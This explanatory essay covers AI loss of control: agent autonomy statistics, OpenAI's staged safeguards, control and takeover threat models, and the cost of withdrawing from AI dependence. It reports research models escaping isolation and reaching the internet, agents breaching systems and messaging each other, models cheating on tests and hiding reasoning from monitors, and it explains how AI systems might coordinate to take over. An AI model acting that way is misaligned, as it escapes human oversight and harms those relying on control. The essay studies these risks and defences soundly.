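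AI agents' abilities are uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. In the six months to July, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether the agents had succeeded.

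The amount of work agents do has grown faster than their success rate. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday, and by October they averaged 5.7 per researcher. If an agent takes one action a minute, that is about 2,700 actions a day per researcher. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take more than seven and a half hours, nearly a full workday.

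People don't read everything AI systems submit for approval, but it is harder to say how much they approve unread. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent let it work without approving each action in more than 40 percent of sessions, and reviewers at a company that doubled its output increasingly approved changes without comment. The first figure covers users who openly waived the check, and the second finding could include careful reviewers who had nothing to add. Neither measures how often someone clicks "approve" without looking, which is the more worrying habit because the records then show a human check that never took place.

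### When the work is building AI

AI companies increasingly delegate parts of building the next model to their current models. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is roughly twice as fast as the historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 times, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

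People still make the largest decisions. OpenAI wrote in September that people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of what its agents produced was high-level planning. This seems to be changing, though. When OpenAI asked researchers about particular ideas behind its model GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people, but they said its coding agent had helped generate key insights for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

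Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could bring broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 because agents had become good at fixing these, and one team stopped holding the sessions so that it could improve other systems. People had also used the sessions to learn from each other how the systems worked, though nobody lost control of anything and the team's time was probably better spent. In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team for three months' access to the best agents.

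### Three factors and three degrees

How long an AI agent works is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. An agent that spends a week sorting a photo archive can do less harm than one that spends a minute controlling a power grid. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* describes three deployment factors that capture this difference: how critical the work is, what the system has access to, and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent that can open a company's email program has access to it, and its permissions determine whether it may send a message without asking.

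In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the safety organisation Apollo Research use nearly the same three factors. They chose these factors because researchers still know little about which of a model's abilities and tendencies would lead to loss of control, but anyone who deploys a model can decide what to connect it to. They would give a system only the permissions it needs for each task. They also warn that an advanced system might manipulate a poorly informed user into granting more.

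Their other contribution is a scale. Stix and colleagues placed twelve scenarios from the literature on a graph according to how severe the harm would be and how hard it would be to interrupt, and found three clusters:

- A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it fairly easily.
- *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very expensive, but possible.
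- *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as can be, such as human extinction.

The scale helps with the argument about whether loss of control has "already happened", since both sides can agree that there have been deviations. It fits the slower routes less well. Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. If people lived comfortably but could never take back control, the loss would be permanent but not maximally severe, so it would fall between the bounded and the strict degrees.

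Stix and colleagues say society enters a "state of vulnerability" when AI systems have, or could get for themselves, enough access, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control. A trigger, such as a misaligned system or an ordinary malfunction, is then enough to cause one. They consider it highly unlikely that a society in this state would never face such a threat, even if engineers solved misalignment.

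Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, but their reasoning is the same as for other small risks that people run year after year. A 1 percent chance each year becomes a 63 percent chance over a century. People also accept such risks from dams and nuclear power stations, and manage them by making accidents rarer and planning for the ones that happen. Stix and colleagues recommend much the same for AI, with emergency plans, strict monitoring and limits on where people may deploy it. Their argument is stronger as a case for these precautions than as a forecast.

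### One model, from training to release

OpenAI's handling of a new model is a good case for trying out these ideas because the company has described what it adds at each stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divided the process into research, staff use and release. The table is based on a Japanese news report about that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

| Stage | How critical is the work? | Access | Permissions |
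|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing of new models | Files and tools in an isolated environment, with no internet | Narrow. Monitors cover all the model's activity, and a detected internet connection stops the job |
| Staff use | OpenAI's daily business, including its software | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal infrastructure | Wide. An AI reviewer sends risky-looking actions back to the employee |
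| Release | Whatever customers use it for | Whatever customers connect it to | Whatever customers allow, apart from uses that OpenAI blocks |

During research, OpenAI knows least about how the model will behave, so it relies on isolation. It accepts that a great many actions in training go through without a person reviewing each one. If an agent briefly reached the internet and a monitor noticed, that would be a deviation.

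The move to staff use is the largest step, and OpenAI calls it a major change in risk. Beforehand, the company tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how the model would have acted. The company has better evidence about the model by then, but it also removes the model's isolation. If an agent at this stage slightly weakened the software that monitors other models, and nobody noticed for three months, engineers would have to recheck everything that had passed the faulty monitor, including the agent's own later work and perhaps a new model's training. This is a plausible case of bounded loss of control because they could still do so, though at great expense.

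Releasing a model adds enormous numbers of users and tasks. OpenAI has outsiders test its most capable models, and after release it looks for people who misuse them. But it can't know how critical each customer's work is. A hospital may connect the model to its booking system in spring and to its pharmacy in autumn without the model moving any further along OpenAI's three stages. A fault in the weights would then affect all such customers at once. This too could be a bounded loss of control. Getting from any of these stages to a strict loss of control would take much more, such as a system that could permanently prevent people from repairing the damage.

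OpenAI requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from one stage to the next. A safety group inside the company may check the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. This addresses the complaint that nobody approves the total autonomy, and is probably better than what most companies that only use AI have. But it works best for changes that come in recognisable steps. The work done by OpenAI's agents grew from less than one workday per human workday to almost six within a few months, without any model having to move to a new stage.

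### The pause of September 2026

OpenAI has failed more than once to keep its research models isolated. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI's agents also compromised part of its own research infrastructure and found a way to exchange messages, although the company had meant to keep them apart. Its security response began the day after an internal service the agents had been using broke down. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help investigate, and METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research published their own reports. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and, according to Fortune (2026), said that until then it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads".

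It responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and announced the pause in August. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold and extended its monitoring.

On 20 September a research model escaped containment again. While working on a training task that involved searching for information, it gained a limited connection to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot, possibly another company's. A monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The job should then have stopped automatically, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that it ran for about two and a half more hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

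OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and stopped running them with tools. It decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved. During the pause it looked for the cause and added two independent layers of blocks. It now trains its most advanced models without internet access, as Campbell (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the isolated environment, so that engineers can find the gaps first.

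OpenAI also rebuilt how it stops jobs. Its *Control Room* describes a central system, connected to all research work that runs the company's models, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The halt happens in the machinery that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on individual researchers remembering to write a stop function. If the central system goes down, the models' output stops too. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

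The new system would have saved most of those two and a half hours. It doesn't shorten the time people need to notice a problem and decide it is serious, because the 35 seconds start only once they have decided. For one kind of problem, a model reaching the internet, the monitors now stop the job without waiting for a person.

The September episode supports both the people who worry about loss of control and those who don't. OpenAI had strengthened the isolation of its agents in August, but within weeks an agent got outside it and the automatic stop failed too. In June, an OpenAI agent had also got past restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics, but the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records.

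However, the monitors worked, a person stopped the agent, and the company then halted its most valuable work for eleven days despite fierce commercial competition. This is evidence against the view that competition always defeats caution. On the scale of Stix and colleagues, the whole episode was a deviation.

It was also an easy test. One agent had gone looking for an answer to its task on computers that OpenAI controlled, and no customer depended on it. Stopping a model that hospitals and banks use every day would be far more disruptive. A pause that works may also stop less than it seems to, because researchers can switch to other models. In August OpenAI put Astra under tighter security because of its possible hacking ability, and the computing power that researchers used on models of its class fell by 59 percent within a week. Other models took up about 85 percent of the computing power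 this freed, so the total hardly changed.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that OpenAI and other companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. The eventual aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make one as rigorous for AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, on the same weekend that OpenAI published its account of how much AI was speeding up its research.

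### What employees fear

Some people inside the companies think all this is inadequate. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, on the news site Axios, that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that the models were far more powerful than the public ones and were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

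Two of their worries concern oversight. First, in reinforcement learning, more capable models get better at passing tests by cheating, sometimes getting around their safety restrictions to do so. Second, researchers have long monitored models by reading the reasoning they write out before they act, but according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors. OpenAI's monitoring caught the September escape, but it would be much less useful against a model that could do this well.

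Some sources think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Some employees fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

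Anonymous accounts aren't evidence of how common these views are, and worried people have more reason than others to call a reporter. Outsiders also can't check what happened in the tests. Still, the two companies' own disclosures make the central claim easy to believe, since OpenAI has publicly admitted that its isolation failed and that it can't yet rely on its models to behave well during research.

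The employees are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse and limit the number of copies and users. But the strongest models would remain at the stage where OpenAI's table of safeguards looks most worrying. They would have access to the company's source code and internal systems, and their main job would be developing new AI. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A company that never released its best model could still use it to build a better one, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice how much of the work people still checked.

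## When does lost control become too costly to regain?

OpenAI could halt its most valuable work for eleven days in September 2026 partly because no hospital or bank was using the models involved. Once people rely on an AI system for something they need, they can stop it only by doing the work themselves or going without. How much people would have to sacrifice to regain control therefore depends on how much work AI systems do and how much of it people could do themselves.

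Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that the two cases in the *International AI Safety Report*'s 2026 definition of loss of control require different preparations. If regaining control is extremely costly, a government needs plans for stopping the systems and recovering afterwards. If it is impossible, such plans are useless, and the government has to prevent the loss of control.

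### The price of switching off

Suppose that a country hands more and more of its services, such as payments, deliveries and the running of its power grid, to AI systems. Let *s* be the share of services that AI runs. Let *m* be the share of people's capacity to run those services that has gone, because operators have retired, forgotten what they knew or never learned it. If the AI systems stopped tomorrow, people would take over what they could, and the share of all services that the country lost would be

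$$L = s \times m$$

The numbers in this example are illustrative. If capacity fades by 15 percent a year, 72 percent of it is left after two years, so *m* is 28 percent. If AI runs 40 percent of services by then, suddenly withdrawing it would cut the country's services by about 11 percent. After six years, only 38 percent of the capacity is left. If AI runs 80 percent of services by then, suddenly withdrawing it would cut services by about 50 percent.

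The loss shrinks as people relearn the work. Suppose they regain 20 percentage points of the original capacity each year, and call this rate *r*. After six years of fading they have 62 points to regain, which takes just over three years. The loss falls in a straight line from 50 percent to zero over that time, so the total loss is the area of a triangle:

$$C = \frac{1}{2} \times sm \times \frac{m}{r} = \frac{s\,m^2}{2r}$$

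| Year of withdrawal | Services run by AI | Capacity gone | Immediate loss | Time to rebuild | Total loss, in months of all services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 28% | 11% | 1.4 years | 0.9 |
| 4 | 60% | 48% | 29% | 2.4 years | 4.1 |
| 6 | 80% | 62% | 50% | 3.1 years | 9.3 |

The first months of a withdrawal in year six would be far worse than the Great Depression, in which American output fell by more than a quarter. But the losses would end, so withdrawal would be "extremely costly" rather than "impossible". Slower rebuilding would increase the losses, but withdrawal would still be possible. At 5 points a year instead of 20, the country would lose about three years' worth of services, spread over more than twelve years. Withdrawal would be impossible if something prevented people from switching the systems off, or if too few people could survive until they had rebuilt.

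The country could avoid most of the loss by training operators before it switched anything off, paying their wages for about three years while the services kept running. This would work only if the AI systems were safe to leave on, as they might be if people had simply stopped checking them. If the systems were working against people, the country might have to switch them off at once and bear the full loss.

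The model treats all services as independent and equally important, which they aren't. Losing a tenth of the electricity supply can stop many other services, while few people would miss a tenth of all advertising. The model also leaves out people's ability to ration and improvise.

### Why nobody acts while it is cheap

Suppose that voters would give up at most a tenth of their services to regain control. In the example, they would have to decide before the end of the second year, when the AI systems are probably working well and hardly anyone wants to stop them. If something frightened the voters in year four, they would have to give up more than twice as much as in year two.

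By then, people may also have less say. Experienced grid operators are best able to tell a minister that the grid could run without AI, and there are fewer of them every year. If *Gradual Disempowerment* is right, companies that profit from AI will have gained political influence at voters' expense.

No country wants to withdraw first, either. A country that withdrew alone in year six would run at half strength while its rivals lost nothing. If every country withdrew together, each would suffer as much, but none would fall behind. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that rival powers could agree even to pause the development of dangerous AI, because they couldn't check on one another and each would continue for fear that the others were working in secret.

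They also compare future AI to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. The comparison illustrates that harm well but fits the loss of control poorly. People have depended on electricity for a century and still control it, because engineers understand the grid and can repair or replace any part of it. The harm from switching AI off matters most when people can no longer correct the AI in any other way.

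### How fast do skills fade?

In a 2014 study, the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and three colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still fly by hand quite well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking involved, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed.

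This fits a 1998 analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, which pooled studies of skills that people had stopped using. After more than a year without practice, average performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations, below the level that about nine in ten people had reached at the end of training. Performance fell more on thinking tasks than on physical ones, which is a concern if AI mostly takes over thinking.

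People can die when operators have lost a skill or never learned it. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. In 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Yet flying has become much safer over the decades in which automation spread, so pilots' dependence on it has done more good than harm overall. Regulators also make pilots prove regularly, in a simulator, that they can handle failures, which hardly any other profession has to do.

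The most direct evidence on AI itself comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish clinics. Doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations before the clinics began using it routinely, and in 22.4 percent afterwards. This is a fall of about a fifth within months, much faster than the 15 percent a year in the example. Sánchez treats it only as a signal, because something else, such as the patients, may also have changed between the two periods.

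A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 percent of examinations at the start, 39.5 percent with AI and 36.3 percent once they no longer had it. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, the first and last figures were practically the same. The six experienced doctors did about equally well throughout.

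Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so this isn't a dispute between rival research groups. The Norwegian estimates are too uncertain to rule out a modest loss, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of another study reassuring. On balance, the evidence for lost skill in colonoscopy is weak.

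It is weaker still as evidence about the model, because all these doctors kept examining patients themselves, whereas an insurer that dismisses its claims staff loses their skills at once. A closer case is Fogbank, a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. When the government needed more of it in the 2000s, it had few records of how workers had made it in the 1980s, and almost all of those workers had left. Scientists eventually found that the old process had depended on an impurity whose importance the original workers had never known. The government did recover the skill, but according to its auditors, the problems cost an extra 69 million dollars and delayed the refurbishing of the warheads by a year.

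### What it has cost to withdraw

In May 2021, criminals locked many of the computers in Ireland's public health service, which then shut down all its computer systems. This was a sudden withdrawal in the model's sense. Staff went back to pen and paper, and hospitals cancelled large numbers of appointments. The attackers handed over the decryption key within a week, but restoring nearly all the systems took until September. Hospitals kept working because many of their staff had worked on paper not long before. Paper would have helped much less if the staff had forgotten how to make the decisions.

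Germany ended its dependence on Russian gas, which many people had thought it couldn't do. In 2021 Russia supplied more than half of Germany's imported gas, and by September 2022 its pipeline deliveries had stopped. The head of the chemical company BASF had warned in spring 2022 that cutting off the gas could cause Germany's worst crisis since the Second World War, while economists led by Rüdiger Bachmann had estimated a loss of between 0.5 and 3 percent of GDP. The economists were much closer, as the economy grew in 2022 and shrank slightly in 2023. Households and firms used less gas, and the country bought more from elsewhere at a high price.

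People who would bear the costs of a withdrawal have a reason to exaggerate them, and governments should expect companies that depend on AI to do the same. But Germany could replace Russian gas at once with Norwegian gas, which burns the same way. A country that stopped using AI to run its power grid could not buy experienced operators on a world market. Switching from one company's AI to another's would be more like what Germany did, but it would not make people any more able to do the work themselves.

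Societies have also given up technologies by choice. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they have since eliminated about 99 percent of them. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a country gained little by letting others go first. Manufacturers had also found substitutes. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 although its substitutes were far worse. Stephen Jarvis and two other economists estimated that the closures after the 2011 Fukushima accident cost 3 to 8 billion euros a year, mostly because coal plants ran more and their pollution killed people. A democracy can thus accept a large and lasting cost to get rid of a technology it fears, whether or not the decision is wise. But most of that cost was invisible to voters, and they would notice a withdrawal from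 AI that stopped their wages.

### When a shock does the switching off

People may not get to choose when to withdraw. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that smaller harms build up until a trigger causes collapse. She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER", named after the harms it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

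By this point in the scenario, AI-made fakes have ruined public debate. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has removed nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. None of this is fatal, but then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, people who no longer trust any source of information ignore emergency instructions, and riots break out. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

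Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how parts of a whole affect each other, to explain why the combined harm exceeds the sum of the separate harms. Each harm makes the next harder to contain, and past some threshold a small disturbance can have enormous effects, as when a glass under rising pressure suddenly shatters. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws on a similar idea, the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". According to this theory, small faults in a complicated system whose parts react quickly to one another can combine into a disaster, even though each part seems to work as intended.

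In the withdrawal model, the cyberattack switches off the AI systems along with the electricity, so the accumulated dependence determines how much people lose on the first day. The other harms slow the rebuilding, because people who distrust their government and are at war with their neighbours can't easily train operators. Kasirzadeh's account is therefore mainly an argument that *r* could be close to zero when it matters most.

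Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good argument that a collapse would spread quickly, but not that it would last. The world economy shrank by about 3 percent in 2020 and grew by about 6 percent in 2021. Connections can also help with recovery. When Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity within seconds in April 2025, engineers restarted the Spanish grid partly with power from France and Morocco, and nearly everyone had electricity again by the next morning. Kasirzadeh's scenario is worse because the neighbouring grids have failed too.

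Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate these questions with a simple sum. Let *p* be the chance of a civilisation-wide catastrophe caused by AI, *Q* the chance that humanity avoids any permanent loss if one happens, and *d* the chance of a permanent loss without any catastrophe. The total risk of permanent loss is

$$p\,(1-Q) + d$$

If *p* were 10 percent and *Q* were 95 percent, Kasirzadeh's route would contribute half a percent. An argument that collapse is likely raises only *p*. Showing that the collapse would be permanent also requires an argument about *Q*, and Kasirzadeh offers much less on that. Gradual disempowerment belongs in *d*, because people could lose their influence while everything kept working.

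Sienicki and Sienicki add that failing to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. In 2000 an observer could have said truthfully that the United States no longer knew how to make Fogbank, but would have been wrong to conclude that it never would again. Anyone who calls a loss permanent has to explain what rules out every way of recovering.

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody can track so many interacting harms. She answers that this is a reason to build monitoring for them. Just as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system, separate bodies would watch different sectors, share their data and look for signs that society was nearing a threshold. The idea is sensible, but nobody knows where the thresholds are, and she leaves the simulations that might find them to future work. Jedlička's complaint that public resistance is left out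 applies here too, since people who had lived through years of such harms would probably try to stop them.

### Keeping withdrawal possible

According to the formula, the total loss grows with the square of the missing capacity, so halving the missing capacity cuts the loss to a quarter. In year six, a country that had lost 31 percent of its capacity would lose about ten weeks' worth of services, compared with nine months' worth if it had lost 62 percent. Doubling the speed of rebuilding only halves the loss, but preparing for faster rebuilding may be cheaper, since a few hundred instructors with up-to-date manuals cost much less than a reserve crew for every service.

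Sienicki and Sienicki recommend fallback systems that don't depend on the AI, tested procedures for switching to them, and staff who keep the necessary expertise. They point out that an organisation can keep the legal right to stop a system, and physical access to it, while losing any workable alternative. They also warn that safeguards that look separate can fail together if they rely on the same infrastructure or on copies of the same model.

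Idle staff cost money, so firms in the two insurers' position would keep them only if a rule bound all their competitors too. Since January 2025, European Union law has required banks and insurers to maintain tested plans for leaving the technology suppliers their critical work depends on. This kind of rule could keep withdrawal from AI possible, but a bank may be able to comply by planning to switch to another supplier's AI, without keeping staff who could do the work themselves. The US Naval Academy went further on a small scale. It stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly out of fear that hackers could disrupt satellite navigation.

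Gruetzemacher's emergency plan begins with containment, which cuts AI systems off from the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity they need to keep operating. People then have to remove the threat before they restore these, because otherwise the systems could start again. He grades the measures by severity. The mildest affect a single data centre at most, the next restrict networks and computing across a region or country, and the most extreme shut down power and production, which could harm billions of people. He says a government should use a measure only when the incident is doing roughly as much damage as the measure would. By that rule, the more a country depends on AI, the worse an incident has to be before its government can justify acting.

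For AI systems that actively resist, Gruetzemacher proposes stepping up the measures one level at a time and keeping each in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. For failures that come from systems interacting too fast or depending on one another too closely, he proposes automatic circuit breakers. American stock exchanges use them to stop trading for 15 minutes when share prices fall 7 percent in a day, as happened four times in March 2020. Nuclear reactors and power grids have similar devices. He thinks governments could introduce circuit breakers for AI now with little political difficulty, and that a breaker that fails should leave the systems disconnected.

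This part of the plan doesn't work for the slow routes. Gruetzemacher lists among these failures what he calls "slow capture", in which people gradually come to depend on AI, lose their skills and stop overseeing it. Slow capture involves no sudden change that would set off a circuit breaker. If someone triggered it anyway, services would stop and the people who used to run them would be gone, whereas a stock exchange can reopen after a 15-minute halt because its traders are still there.

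His proposals for resilience are more useful here. Backup power and stocks of food and medicine would make any shutdown less harmful, so leaders would be readier to order one. He also wants to prevent the worst cases, for instance by building robots that stop unless people regularly renew their authorisation, and power stations that people can shut down by hand even after a hack. These measures need no breakthrough in AI safety, but most would work only if many countries adopted them, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he hasn't dealt with international coordination. Any model whose weights people have already downloaded could also keep running wherever there was no shutdown.

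Nobody has measured how well any large industry could still work without AI. Rehearsals would be a cheap way to find out. A hospital could run one ward without AI for a day every few months and record which tasks its staff struggled with, while it still employed people who could teach them those tasks.

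## Can control be lost for good if no one holds a decisive advantage?

One possible objection to the idea that people could lose control of AI without Bostrom's single dominant machine is that they could learn to work without AI. For example, a hospital that can run one ward without AI for a day could learn to run all its wards that way if it had to.

On one view, people can lose control of AI for good only if someone or something holds a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for enough strength to defeat the whole of humanity. If people could still shut the AI systems down or overpower them by all acting together, the loss would be reversible, though reversing it might be slow and expensive. If they could not do so even together, something would be strong enough to defeat all of humanity, and so would have that advantage.

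Time strengthens the objection, because a permanent loss has to survive every later attempt to reverse it. Suppose that in any given year there is only a 2 percent chance that people manage to act together. The chance that they have still not done so after *T* years is

$$(1-0.02)^T$$

which is one half after 34 years and less than 2 percent after 200. Stix and colleagues used the same kind of reasoning to argue that a vulnerable society would almost certainly meet a trigger sooner or later. Here it works in people's favour.

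However, the objection leaves out the possibility of a stalemate. During the Cold War, the United States could not have overthrown the Soviet government without suffering terrible destruction, and the Soviet Union could not have conquered the United States. Neither controlled the other or held a decisive advantage. People might likewise face AI systems that they can't switch off but that can't defeat them, such as copies in data centres that a hostile state protects. People would then have lost control of those copies, perhaps for good, but would still run their own countries.

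Another problem with the objection is that humanity could be defeated by many parties rather than one, as Bostrom's comparison with gorillas shows. No person, company or government dominates the world, and people often fight each other, yet gorillas cannot take charge of their own future. Having ten times as many human governments would not change that.

### An advantage that AI systems hold together

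Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues for such a collective advantage in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He assumes AI systems that are no cleverer than skilled people and have no bodies, so they can do only what a person could do from a computer at home. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each.

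Karnofsky assumed this would happen around 2036. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents, which suggests that his number was not excessive, although today's agents still fail at many tasks that skilled people can do.

He also answers the hope that a balance of power would protect people if many companies and governments had AI. That protection would last only while the AI systems remained rivals. If they were willing to join forces against people, humanity would face all of them together, however many owners they had.

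This shows that a large enough group of AI systems might win a fight, but not that they would start one. Karnofsky discusses their motives in other essays and here supposes that "for some weird reason" the systems coordinate against people. A large population of AI systems is also less of an advantage while people own the buildings, power lines and chip factories. He agrees that the ability to unplug servers would make things harder for the systems, but thinks a large population of them would probably find human allies and machines safe from shutdown.

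The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also rejects the assumption that catastrophe requires a runaway AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he distinguishes five things that people often conflate, including fast progress, a large lead for one group, and a system that improves itself. Each can happen without the others, and he thinks serious risk could arise without any of them.

In a later essay, Carlsmith describes a "global vulnerability condition", in which people keep their power only because their efforts to restrict AI systems succeed or because the systems choose not to take it. A single system with a decisive advantage is the extreme case. Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to avoid that case, because the first superintelligent system would arrive in a world full of slightly weaker ones that could help to restrain it. But people would then depend on the weaker systems.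 If those systems joined the stronger one, or independently stopped following instructions, people might be unable to stop any of them.

Relying more on AI systems to hold one another back makes it less likely that one system will dominate, but it increases the harm the systems could do together. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that competition among many AI systems will keep people safe.

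### Do the AI systems have to cooperate?

Carlsmith also explains why the classical argument is simpler when one system is dominant. An AI system that considered seizing power would have to weigh the value of success *V*, the cost of failure *F*, its reluctance *I* to do what the attempt required, and the value *S* of carrying on as instructed. In a simplified form, if the attempt would succeed with probability *p*, it is worthwhile when

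$$pV-(1-p)F-I>S$$

If *V* and *F* are both 100, *I* is 20 and *S* is 10, the system should try only if its chance of success is above 65 percent, so a system with an even chance would do better to carry on working. A system with a decisive advantage is almost certain to succeed, so it can ignore how bad failure would be. It can also choose among many methods and avoid those it is reluctant to use.

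If one system acting alone had a 1 percent chance of taking control, but all the systems acting together had a 99 percent chance, none would act unless it expected most of the others to act too. Karnofsky compares this to revolutions, in which people can go from obeying to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. A period without incidents would therefore be weak evidence that AI systems were safe. But people could also make it harder for the systems to coordinate, for example by monitoring their messages and using models from developers with different training methods.

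Carlsmith lists further difficulties for a conspiracy among AI systems. All the systems it needs must be misaligned. If they want different things, they have to strike a deal, and each gets a smaller share than it would by winning alone. Even copies of one model might not share a goal, since each might want power for itself, like clones of a selfish person. Some systems might also get a better deal from people than from other AI systems.

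AI systems could also overwhelm people without agreeing on anything. In an example of Carlsmith's, one company's best model goes rogue, people ask another company's model to help stop it, and that model then independently goes rogue too. If the two failures were years apart, people could deal with them one at a time. If each of five leading models had an independent 10 percent chance of failing in a given year, all five would fail in the same year about once in 100,000 years. But models with similar training, or models exposed to the same shock, don't fail independently. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes simultaneous failures across many systems as, in effect, coordination.

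In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several versions of a story in which people lose control to a "production web" without any AI rebellion. Companies buy software that does their managers' work, and those that don't buy it fall behind. Mostly automated companies in mining, construction, property and energy begin to trade mainly with each other, until together they can run without anything from outside. They give their former workers generous retirement packages and sell people excellent goods very cheaply, so nobody can prove in court that they have done any harm. Even their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time people agree that something is wrong, the factories are too well defended, and too much a part of everyone's life, to close.

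In one version managers lose their jobs first, and in another engineers do. In a third, banks and regulators try to keep up, but countries with looser rules boom and the stricter ones give way. Critch varies the details to show that the outcome depends on competition rather than any particular company. He compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person. Similarly, repairing or closing one AI company would achieve little, because others would take over its role.

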